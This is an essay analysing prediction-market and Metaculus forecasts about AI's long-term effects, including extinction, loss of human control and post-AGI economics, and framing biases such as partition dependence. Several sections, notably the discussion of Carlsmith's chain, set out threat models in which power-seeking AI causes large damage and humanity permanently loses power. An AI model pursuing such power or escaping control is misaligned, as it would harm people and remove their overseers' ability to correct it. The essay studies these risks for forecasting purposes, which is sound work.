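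3. Most forecasters receive a payment based on how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one.
4. The last few receive a flat fee instead.

If the final forecast is r, the score for a forecast q is

S(q) = r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

Each forecaster is paid her score minus the previous forecaster's score. Suppose the previous forecast was 50%, she enters 60%, and the final forecast is 70%. Her score is −0.632 and the previous forecaster's is −0.693, so she gains 0.061. If the final forecast is 40% instead, she loses 0.061. If everyone repeats the same number, every payment is zero, so forecasters can't profit by agreeing on an arbitrary figure.

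The final forecaster's report can be used in place of the true answer because she has seen every earlier report. People near the end are paid a flat fee because they might otherwise profit by misleading her, with few forecasters left to correct the error. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is.

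The proof assumes that forecasters share the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the true outcome. People forecasting the five worlds disagree about the basics, and many have probably read the same arguments. tailcalled's market also has a known closing year, lets people trade repeatedly and pays no flat fee to the last traders. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the market's price reflects honest beliefs. tailcalled's right to overrule the price ties it to the facts to some extent, but only if someone is still there to use that right in 2150.

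### Why the platforms might differ

Metaculus and the moderators' market on Manifold differ in several ways. The moderators' market settles a century later. If humanity is extinct by 2050, it will also be extinct by 2150, so with the same forecasters and the same definition, the later deadline can only raise the probability of Paperclipalypse. Manifold's answer also covers outcomes "similar" to extinction, which should raise it further. Yet the moderators' market gives 7%, less than half the Metaculus figure, so something else must have more than offset the effect of the deadline.

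The later deadline could explain other parts of the gap. AI might still be a tool in 2050 and become autonomous afterward, which would favor Singularia. An AI dystopia in 2050 might also have ended by 2150. More time should make AI-Fizzle less likely, and its figure is slightly lower on Manifold.

The choice of judge could also affect the forecasts. If people can disagree about whether a future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, forecasters have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the future. One commenter on tailcalled's market joked that an AI dystopia would force the market to settle as Singularia. Traders who worry about this should pay less for AI-Dystopia shares, which would fit the low 9% in both Manifold markets. But AI-Dystopia stood at 31% in the earliest copy of tailcalled's market, under the same judge, so this worry can't be the whole explanation.

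The two crowds may have different views. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey in which most Manifold users were aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement, a community concerned with reasoning and AI risk. This doesn't obviously explain why the Manifold market would be more optimistic than Metaculus. Bots also do much of the trading on Manifold, whereas the Metaculus community prediction normally excludes them.

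Two questions on the same site can also get answers that seem to conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) noted that, a week after Metaculus opened its five-worlds question, Paperclipalypse stood at 11%, while the site's direct question on human extinction by 2100 stood at 1.5%. If Paperclipalypse requires extinction by 2050, no consistent person could give both answers. The post suggested that different groups may have answered the two questions. Rescaling the medians could explain only a little of the sevenfold gap. The format may also be the cause, because the five-worlds question has no option for a severe catastrophe that some people survive, and forecasters may have put that possibility under Paperclipalypse.

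The last possible explanation is that the platforms combine forecasts differently. One determined buyer can move a Manifold price much further than one forecaster can usually move a Metaculus median. The two Manifold markets may also have used different formulas, since tailcalled's ran on an older multiple-choice mechanism, according to the description of the moderators' market.

The comparison can't separate the effects of judge, crowd and mechanism, because all three differ between the sites. It also can't show that the sites differ persistently. In tailcalled's market, the probability of the good worlds has ranged from 41% to 72%, although the judge, wording, deadline and platform stayed the same. That 31-point range is wider than the 27-point gap between Metaculus and the moderators' market, so chance trading alone could produce the gap.

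Traders in a busy market would at least close the gap between the two Manifold prices. At the latest prices in the copies, a YES share in Paperclipalypse costs Ṁ0.07 in the moderators' market, and a NO share costs Ṁ0.70 in tailcalled's. Together they cost Ṁ0.77 and pay Ṁ1 if both markets settle the same way, a gain of about 30%, but a trader would have to wait until 2150 to collect it. One trader pointed out that the markets were duplicates, in case "anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

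## How much depends on what counts as a good outcome?

Metaculus and Manifold users chose among the same five worlds, but most forecasts about AI and humanity's future don't share a list of answers, and each has its own standard for a good outcome. On Metaculus alone, the standards range from people still being alive to the AI transition being positive, and the forecasts are mostly lower when the standard is higher.

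| What has to be true | Chance on Metaculus | Forecasters and date |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are not extinct five years after AGI | 99% | 168, October 2026 |
| AI has not cut the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 98% | 76, October 2025 |
| No AI catastrophe this century cuts the population by 95% | 97% | Calculated from three questions |
| No AI catastrophe this century cuts the population by 10% | 91% | Calculated from two questions |
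| The world economy grows faster than its recent 3% or so a year | More than 75% | 35, October 2026 |
| AGI has not caused an existential catastrophe | About 65% | Rough calculation |
| People are more satisfied with their lives than today | Roughly even | 49, October 2025 |
| The transition to AI far beyond human ability is positive | 50% | 451, October 2025 |

The order is partly a matter of judgment, since an economy could grow quickly in a world that most people would hate. The growth and satisfaction rows describe the world five years after AGI, assuming people have survived. Some forecasters outside Metaculus use an even stricter standard, which requires a future that achieves at least 20% of its possible value.

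### Staying alive

On will_aldred's Metaculus question, 142 forecasters put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 2% in late October 2025. A year later, the forecast was 1%, with 168 forecasters. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000...* (lbiii, 2024) has a later deadline and allows for a few survivors, and 76 forecasters gave it a 2% chance. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and its community prediction was 1% in November 2025, with about 1,700 forecasters.

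Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the chance that a particular disaster does not happen by a particular date. A 99% chance of survival five years after AGI includes futures in which AI has killed half of humanity and futures in which everyone dies in the sixth year. The 98% on lbiii's question also includes futures in which a nuclear war kills everyone, because AI would not be the cause.

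A forecaster could agree with the crowd's 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI and still put the chance of a good outcome at 55% rather than 99%. She might assign 4% to later extinction, 10% to a catastrophe that many people survive, and 30% to permanent oppression or loss of control.

Metaculus users seem to expect much of the danger to come after the five-year window. Another question on the site is about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. In October 2025, the median answer from 71 forecasters was February 2046, with a quarter of the probability before May 2033 and a quarter after 2086. If AGI arrives in August 2032, the median date on Metaculus in March 2026, the window ends in August 2037, and between a quarter and a half of the extinction probability falls before then. A 2% chance of extinction inside the window would therefore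 imply a total of 4% to 8% by 2300.

The median also doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are, and subtracting it from 100% carries over that omission. In January 2025, lbiii's Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000...* had 44 forecasters, a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. The same forecasts therefore implied a 99% chance of avoiding this disaster by the median and 81% by the mean.

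### The Ragnarök chain

Other Metaculus questions break the risk into steps. In October 2018 a user called Tamay began the Ragnarök series, which takes its name from the end of the world in Norse myth. The series covers several possible causes, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. For AI, the chain has three links:

1. Will the population fall by at least 10% within any five years by 2100? Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10% during...*, had 413 forecasters and a community prediction of 35% around the end of October 2025.
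2. If a global catastrophe of that size occurs, will a failure of AI be the cause? The figure was 25% in June 2026, with 468 forecasters, on Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*.
3. If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by 95% or more? The figure was 30% that month, with 329 forecasters, according to Metaculus. The series allows 25 years for the larger fall.

A 10% fall in population over five years would require deaths on an unprecedented scale. About 60 million people die each year, so even if nobody had a child for five years, the population would shrink by only about 4%.

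Multiplying the first two links gives the chance of an AI catastrophe:

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%

Multiplying by the last link gives the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity:

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.026, or 2.6%

A near-extinction that killed 95% of 8 billion people would leave 400 million, about as many as were alive in the late Middle Ages. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below...* (2021) covers the chance that extinction would follow a population collapse. Its 44 forecasters gave 29% in one copy, with the middle half of forecasts between 8% and 50%, and the figure was 22% in November 2025. Multiplying the 2.6% by either figure gives a chance of AI-caused extinction of 0.6% to 0.8%, well below the 2% on lbiii's question.

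That gap may come from a real difference between the events, because the 22% and 29% figures cover a population collapse from any cause. After a nuclear war, 400 million survivors could rebuild, whereas an AI that had deliberately killed 95% of humanity might go on to kill the rest. If three quarters of AI near-extinctions ended with fewer than 5,000 people alive, the chain would also give 2%.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Metaculus forecasts contradict each other. When it was published, the Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.3%, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from all causes. Both could be right only if about one in 40 near-extinctions led to complete extinction. Forecasters who have considered that step directly think it is far more likely than that.

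The later figures are much more consistent with each other. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question give a 10% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, reduces the population by 95% or more. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of a catastrophe and the 22% to 29% chance for the step to extinction gives 0.8% to 1.0%, close to the direct forecast of 1% on jzima's question. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the copies come from different dates.

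The chain itself has been less stable than its latest value suggests.

| Date | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe kills 95% or more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 2.7% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The October 2024 figures come from Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*. Since then, the implied chance of near-extinction by AI has fallen by about two thirds, although forecasters now give a higher chance of some kind of catastrophe. But the direct forecast of extinction within five years of AGI was 1% in October 2024, 2% a year later and 1% again in October 2026.

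Most of the drop comes from the last probability in the chain, which fell from 68% to 57% by December 2024 as the number of forecasters on Metaculus rose from 226 to 230. If nobody else changed a forecast, the four new forecasters held about 13% of the weight. According to a copy of the question by Tamay, the figure had fallen to 22% by August 2025. It later recovered to 30%. A reader who multiplied the probabilities in different months would have reached very different conclusions about AI.

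Multiplying medians can also give a figure that nobody believes. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different link and 10% to the other two. Each puts the chance of near-extinction at 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.6%. The median for every link is 10%, so the product of the medians is 0.1%. On Metaculus the links also have different forecasters, which makes it less likely that the product matches anyone's view.

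### Alive but not in control

People could survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, an outcome between catastrophe and a good one. Researchers who study the long-term future call both this outcome and extinction an existential catastrophe. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) has a separate forecast for each period in which AGI might arrive. The risk is 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% in the 2040s and 2050s, and 15% in the rest of the century. The page labels these figures "My Prediction", so it is not entirely clear whose they are. But the essay on aggregated risk forecasts reports a similar range for the crowd, from 50% down to 9.3%.

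To get a single overall risk, a forecaster has to weight each period's risk by the chance that AGI arrives then. One participant in *Forecasting thread*, a discussion that led to the Metaculus question, did this with their own estimates. The risks ran from 65% for arrival before 2025 to 45% for arrival after 2060, and the weighted total was about 50%.

The AGI dates on Metaculus in October 2026 imply roughly a 42% chance of arrival before 2030, 38% in the 2030s and 20% later. These shares are estimates from the quartiles. Applying the question's risks to them gives

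0.42 × 50% + 0.38 × 28% + 0.20 × 16% = 35%

This is at least 17 times the forecast for extinction within five years of AGI. The two forecasts can be consistent only if nearly all existential catastrophes leave people alive for at least five years. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted dictatorship, or about people slowly handing decisions to machines, could hold that view, but not someone who uses "existential risk" to mean extinction. Without comments from the forecasters, it's hard to know how many belong to each group.

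### Richer, with fewer jobs and no happier

Forecasts about material conditions come mainly from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions. Unless a question states otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused extinction. The table's last column gives rounded recent values for comparison.

| Measure, five years after AGI | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Recent value |
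|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economic growth per year | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 | About 3% |
| US employment as a share of population | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 | Just under 60% |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 3.2% to 8.3% | 35 | 8% to 10%, depending on the poverty line |
| Life satisfaction | 5.18 | 4.51 to 6.58 | 49 | About 5.5, averaging across countries |
| US inequality (Gini index) | 48.7 | 39.8 to 58.7 | 29 | About 42 or 49, depending on the statistics used |

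The life satisfaction forecast dates from October 2025 and the others from October 2026. At 7.4% a year, the world economy would double in about ten years instead of 23. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but far from the explosive growth some people expect after AGI. The median was 9.45% in an earlier copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual...* (2024), when the question had 32 forecasters. As three more people joined, the top of the middle half of forecasts fell from 23.3% to 11.6%. Three newcomers hold about 27% of the weight in a crowd this small.

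The employment forecast implies that about a third of the jobs in today's America would be gone, relative to population. Whether this counts for or against a good outcome depends on how people without jobs would live. If they received a generous share of the new wealth, the same 39.7% could describe a world of leisure. The poverty forecast of 6.5% is hardly utopian, even though the world would be much richer. With a population of 8.79 billion, the median forecast as of October 2026, about 570 million people would be in extreme poverty. The poverty forecast has been fairly stable, and was 6.82% when Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what % of people will be living in...* had only 16 forecasters.

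Life satisfaction is the closest of these measures to what most people mean by a good outcome. In February 2025, 32 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024) gave a median of 5.62. The median had dropped to 5.18 by October, and will_aldred's question page showed the same figure in November. If the scores use the 0-to-10 scale common in international surveys, the crowd first expected people to be slightly happier than today, then slightly less happy. But weighting today's average by population would change it from the 5.5 in the table, perhaps by enough to erase the expected decline. If none of the original 32 revised or withdrew a forecast, the 17 newcomers held about 80% of the weight in October, so the median may have dropped only because more pessimistic people joined.

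The meaning of the inequality forecast, 48.7, depends on the baseline. The US Census Bureau's index for household income is close to 49, so the forecast would mean almost no change from that figure, but it would mean a large increase in inequality from the World Bank's figure of about 42. Readers need the resolution criteria to know which comparison is right.

Because the series assumes survival, pessimists can enter optimistic numbers. Someone who gives extinction a 60% chance, but expects the economy to grow by 20% a year if people survive, should enter 20% on the growth question. This combination is plausible. In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, a staff member who has since left the company put their own "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, at around 60%. The announcement also recommends that readers examine forecasters'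 reasoning on certain long-term questions before giving the figures much weight. There was little to examine in October 2026, when the growth and poverty questions had three comments each and the one on deaths from infectious disease had none.

The medians also need not be consistent with one another. In November 2025, 28 forecasters put world energy use five years after AGI at 422,000 terawatt-hours, more than double today's. Five years of 7.4% growth would make the economy only 43% larger. Even with ordinary growth before AGI arrives, energy use would have to grow much faster than the economy, though in recent decades it has grown more slowly. Data centers could reverse that pattern, but it's also possible that people who expect dramatic change answered the energy question and more cautious people answered the growth question.

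### Which gaps are contradictions

Two forecasts contradict each other if one event can't happen without the other but has the higher probability. The 1% for extinction within five years of AGI is compatible with the 50% for a positive transition on question 4118. The 9% for an AI catastrophe is also compatible with the 2.6% for near-extinction, since most catastrophes could kill less than 95% of humanity.

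Some of the extinction forecasts contradict each other. Extinction within five years of AGI would also be extinction before 2100, unless AGI arrives after 2095. In autumn 2025, the forecast was 2% for extinction within five years of AGI but 1% for extinction before 2100 from any cause. These are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2095 is at most 50%, and Metaculus users expect AGI decades earlier. The forecasts for when the last human would die make the conflict worse, because they imply that at least three quarters of the 4% to 8% total falls before 2100, which is at least 3% from AI alone.

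The 2% on lbiii's question also conflicts with jzima's 1%, though less clearly. For both to be right, a few people would still have to be alive in 2100 in at least half of the futures in which AI cuts the population below 5,000. Rounding probably doesn't explain either conflict, because Metaculus shows decimals on other questions. The largest mismatch is between lbiii's 2% and the 16.5% for Paperclipalypse on the five-worlds question, which is about eight times as high even though the five-worlds deadline is 50 years earlier.

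As with the five-worlds question, different people may have answered the questions that conflict. The question on extinction before 2100 has been open since 2017 and has about 1,700 forecasters, while only 142 people had answered the one on extinction after AGI. A comment on the essay about aggregated risk forecasts suggests that people who are more interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in them. If they are also more worried, narrow questions about AI would get higher figures than a famous question that attracts a broader crowd. Metaculus could check this by comparing the answers of people who forecast on both extinction questions. If their answers were consistent, the conflict would come from who chose to answer each question, but if they also gave the five-year window a higher probability than the whole century, they would be contradicting themselves.

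## Does listing more ways for things to go well raise the forecast?

The 20% standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. He created Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on why such an outcome would happen. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future, and if people alive today don't die or suffer some other awful fate. Yudkowsky defines the best future by "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better.

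Traders choose among 17 answers, of which 15 are stories of success (lettered A to O), one is a catch-all and one is a joke. Many of the stories concern alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims people intend. The table gives the leading answers in three copies of the market and in a duplicate with the same answers.

| Reason for the okay outcome (shortened) | 559 traders | 582 traders | 593 traders | Duplicate, 13 traders |
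|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Training on human data and feedback is enough to make AI kind | 17% | 17% | 19% | 4% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough to fix problems safely | 8% | 7% | 18% | 10% |
| Something wonderful that isn't on the list | 8% | 9% | 16% | 7% |
| C. Ordinary alignment methods work on the first critical try | 15% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| M. AI does the alignment research | 13% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
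| K. A new and more controllable kind of AI overtakes today's | 9% | 7% | 6% | 20% |
| B. Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort | 5% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| D. Early AGIs can't align their successors, so they work honestly with people | 1.2% | 11% | 1.3% | 6% |

### Prices for reasons, not for a good outcome

The prices divide 100% among the possible reasons for an okay outcome, on the assumption that one happens, so they don't show how likely AI is to turn out well. One trader could give an okay outcome a 5% chance and another 90%, and both could think 19% is the right price for J. The first would then put the overall chance of success through J at about 1%, and the second at 17%.

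A separate Manifold market gave a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's market would resolve "N/A", which cancels all bets. Subtracting that from 100% doesn't give the chance of an okay outcome either. Manifold could cancel the market because the question was faulty, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to cancel it.

This market doesn't forecast whether success will happen, so adding another success story can't raise its forecast of success. It can change which kind of success looks likely. Answers C, I, J and M all describe futures in which alignment proves manageable without a heroic effort, and together they had 55% in the copy with 593 traders. If Yudkowsky had offered them as one answer, traders might not have given it 55%.

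### The dispute over 20%

One trader called the threshold "ridiculously, insanely high". Suppose value is proportional to the number of galaxies used, and the best attainable future would use ten billion. A future in which people flourished across one billion galaxies would then reach only 10% of the best attainable value, and would not count as okay. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would find that absurd. But if value does keep growing with resources, this future loses nine tenths of the possible value, and the difference between 10% and 20% is far larger than everything humanity has achieved so far.

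Another trader thought that capturing 20% would be harder than solving alignment. Many quantities in the universe, such as galaxy sizes, vary enormously, so the trader argued that people would need a kind of luck they can't yet imagine to get so large a share.

The threshold also affects the prices of particular answers. In answer L, civilization collapses before AGI and a wiser one replaces it. One trader argued that L must be wrong because the delay would put too much of the universe out of reach. Another replied that it depends on how well the new civilization could use what the old one left behind. With a threshold of 1%, the first trader's objection would be much weaker.

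### The same answers at different prices

*If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* has a duplicate that was intended to let traders bet directly against an answer. Without that option, someone who thinks one answer is overpriced has to buy the other 16 to lower its price, which gives enthusiasts an advantage. But comments on the original now include bets on NO, so the two markets no longer differ in this way.

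Their prices still differ widely. J costs nearly five times as much in the original as in the duplicate, while K costs over three times as much in the duplicate. Only 13 people had traded in the duplicate, so a few purchases could explain both gaps.

Prices in the original also fluctuated. D rose from 1.2% to 11% and fell back to 1.3%, while the combined price of C, I, J and M fell from 53% to 44% and then rose to 55%. In a discussion below *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, one trader asked why K had gone to 80%, and another answered that a user called Krantz had strong beliefs about it.

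Krantz also appears in a third version, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where users submit the answers. The top answer, at 15%, is "We create a truth economy", with a link to one of Krantz's markets. The next two are "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%, and a claim that Yudkowsky is working on the wrong problem, at 12%. These three answers are self-promotion and mockery, and together they hold 41% of the probability.

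A few of the serious answers in the users' version roughly match answers in Yudkowsky's. Preventing dangerous AI through worldwide coordination had 6% in the users' version and 3% in his latest copy, and a lasting balance of power had 3% and 1.5%. The wording differs in both cases, so these gaps can't be attributed to the list alone.

### Why more detail can mean more probability

Yudkowsky warned traders that his own list could raise their forecasts, because people give a possibility more probability when someone divides it into many parts and leaves the alternative whole. He had written 15 success stories without room to explain why each was unlikely, and had not listed the ways to fail.

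Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, and Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. People judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula for the judged probability of A when B is the only alternative:

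P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "AI turns out well" and "AI turns out badly" each have a support of 1, so each gets 50%. A survey then replaces the first description with three success stories, which remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Support for success rises to 1.5, so its probability rises to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If the survey had instead divided failure into three stories and raised its support to 1.5, the probability of success would have dropped to 1/2.5, or 40%.

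Tversky and Koehler found both effects in experiments. For example, people thought a death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes was more probable than a death from natural causes, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. The list may have acted as a hint, since people could assume that a researcher mentions cancer for a reason. To test this, they asked each person what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, using the last digit of the person's phone number as the number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford also gave inconsistent answers about a hypothetical patient.

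Brenner and Koehler describe people judging the probability that each of five suspects in a murder mystery was guilty. The probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the evidence against every suspect was stronger. Someone who reads persuasive essays about five different AI futures could likewise give each too much probability when judging them one at a time.

The stories have to be plausible to raise the forecast, though. Other experiments found that listing unusual examples of a category can make the whole category seem less likely. In Yudkowsky's answer F, an "amazingly clever idea" tricks an otherwise uncontrollable AGI into using the galaxies well. A list full of such stories might make success look harder.

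### The pull toward equal shares

Even when the answers must total 100%, a long list can shift probability between good and bad outcomes.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased toward an equal share for every listed answer, which makes the result depend on how the list is divided. This is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and don't adjust far enough toward what they believe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of the two. In a simple version, with w as the strength of the pull,

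judged chance of good = (1 − w) × belief + w × (good answers / all answers)

A forecaster believes that AI has a 40% chance of turning out well, and w is 0.3.

| Answers offered | Equal share for "good" | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, AI never matters much | 1 of 3, or 33% | 38% |
| Three kinds of good, bad, AI never matters much | 3 of 5, or 60% | 46% |
| Good, three kinds of bad, AI never matters much | 1 of 5, or 20% | 34% |

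Her belief is the same in every row, but her answer varies by 12 points. If she had no opinion, w would be 1, and her answer would rise from one third to three fifths when the good answers went from one of three to three of five. The five-worlds list has two good and two bad worlds, so giving each world an equal share favors neither side.

Even the wording of a single question can suggest a list of possibilities. In a 2003 experiment, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, and the second suggests seven. Across three pairs of questions like this, 49% of answers to the second wording exactly matched the probability you get by treating every possibility on the longer list as equally likely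 (1/7 in this example), compared with 19% of answers to the first.

The effect persisted even when people had some relevant knowledge. In another of their experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates.

The original experiments used small groups of 32 to 53 people. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated them with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in the letter experiment and in two of the three pairs of questions. The third pair gave no consistent support, and neither did a test in which people chose between gambles. In the original gamble test, 23% took the riskier gamble under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. The failure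 to repeat this result might suggest that people are less prone to the bias when money is involved, as it is in betting markets.

Evidence from real and experimental markets points the other way. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found price patterns that fit partition dependence in four settings:

- In a laboratory experiment, 192 people bet on financial, sports and weather events, as The Journalist's Resource describes.
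- A field experiment on basketball and World Cup football ran for several weeks.
- Traders at financial institutions bet on the values of economic statistics.
- Bettors wagered on horse races with a total of 6.3 million starts. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, they gave long shots better odds when fewer horses were running.

Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no alternative theory explains all four results, though each result might have another explanation on its own. For instance, a long shot has fewer rivals to beat in a small field.

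### Signs of the bias in Yudkowsky's market

An equal split among 17 answers gives each 5.9%. One trader used this as a standard, arguing that most answers should be within a factor of ten of about 6% and asking why so many fairly plausible ones were below 0.5%. That argument only works if Yudkowsky's 17 answers are the natural way to divide the possibilities. If he had split J into four versions, the same reasoning would have given J's idea four shares instead of one.

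In the duplicate with 13 traders, 12 of the 17 prices were within a factor of two of the equal share, compared with only six in the original with 593 traders. That would fit a bias that trading gradually corrects, but if Manifold opened every answer at the same price, the duplicate's prices may have stayed near the equal share simply because there were few bets.

In the joke answer, the outcome is okay because someone divided good outcomes into many categories and "Reality is very impressed with how disjunctive this sounds". (A disjunctive claim can come true in several ways.) Yudkowsky is mocking the idea that writing a longer list makes success more likely. Nothing could make the answer true, so its price should be close to zero. In the copy of *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* with 559 traders, its price was 3%, more than twice that of a lasting balance of power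 among AGIs. It had fallen to 1.3% by the time 582 people had traded. Some buyers were probably joking too, so the 3% isn't a clean measure of bias.

Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject weakens the pull toward equal shares, although leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this with a model in which people recall examples and combine them with a starting assumption of equal shares. Suppose that assumption counts as one imaginary example of each possibility, and someone remembers four similar weeks, in one of which Sunday was the hottest day. If she considers two possibilities, Sunday or any other day, her estimate for Sunday is (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%. If she considers each of the seven days separately, it is (1 + 1)/(4 + 7), or 18%. With 40 remembered weeks and ten hottest Sundays, the estimates are 26% and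 23%. Nobody can remember a previous AGI, so forecasts of its effects should be among the judgments that the list of possibilities affects most.

A short list can also give the wrong answer. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, car mechanics estimated how often various faults keep a car from starting. When the researchers left some faults off the list, the mechanics should have moved all of those faults' probability to "other problems", but they moved only about half. People who were not mechanics did worse. A forecast with "good" as a single answer may likewise be too low because forecasters forget some of the ways to succeed. The experiments show that two lists can produce inconsistent answers, but a forecaster needs other evidence to decide which answer is closer to the truth.

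### Breaking a bad outcome into required steps

Only one item on a list of alternatives has to happen, but every step in a chain of requirements does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps that must all occur by 2070, and estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their medians with his estimates.

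| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some such AI seeks power and does at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
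| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps together about twice Carlsmith's probability (42% against 21%), but gave the last three about one fiftieth of his (0.5% against 25%). Part of the second gap is about values, since Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a matter of ethics. Someone who thinks people could live well under AI rule might accept the first five steps and still reject the sixth.

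### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky uses the term "Multiple Stage Fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by breaking it into a long chain of steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if every probability is correct, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them well.

Forecasters might forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A superforecaster who gives a 5% chance to humanity losing power should be imagining a world in which power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. If she imagines today's world instead, her 5% may be too low.

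People may also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. A yes-or-no step has two answers, so partition dependence would pull its forecast toward 50%. If a forecaster gives 50% a weight of 0.2 and the true probability a weight of 0.8, a step with a true probability of 95% gets a forecast of 86%. Across six such steps, the true probabilities multiply to 74%, but the forecasts multiply to 40%.

The same pull can make a product too high. Suppose five steps each have a true probability of 95% and the sixth has 2%. The true product is 1.5%, but the pull turns the 2% into 11.6%, and the forecaster gets 5.5%. So the answer will tend to be too low when all the steps are likely, but may be too high when one is very unlikely. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about which kind of chain this is.

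A third objection is that a chain follows only one route. Carlsmith notes many other ways to worry about AI, so his 5% does not cover all AI risk. The forecast also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks down. If a safe future requires six achievements and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 26%. A forecaster who starts from that chain will be much more pessimistic than one who starts from Carlsmith's.

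In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the number of steps in the argument raises real questions, but replied that a single direct estimate can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer steps, and in terms of the conclusion being false as well as true. The argument can evidently be divided in different ways, since *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of it with different claims, including one about whether an AI knows it is in training. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*.

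The superforecasters' other answers are at most weak evidence for the critics' view. Their overall probability for the six steps was 1%, five times the product of their medians. But, as with the Ragnarök chain, a product of medians may match nobody's view, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1%, but that figure covers 130 more years and uses a different definition of the AI.

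Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their step probabilities was higher or lower than the probability they would have given directly, or about the same. But someone who has just worked through six steps may adjust the direct estimate to fit them. Randomly assigning some forecasters to estimate only the steps and others only the conclusion would avoid that problem.

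## What happens when the wording is varied at random?

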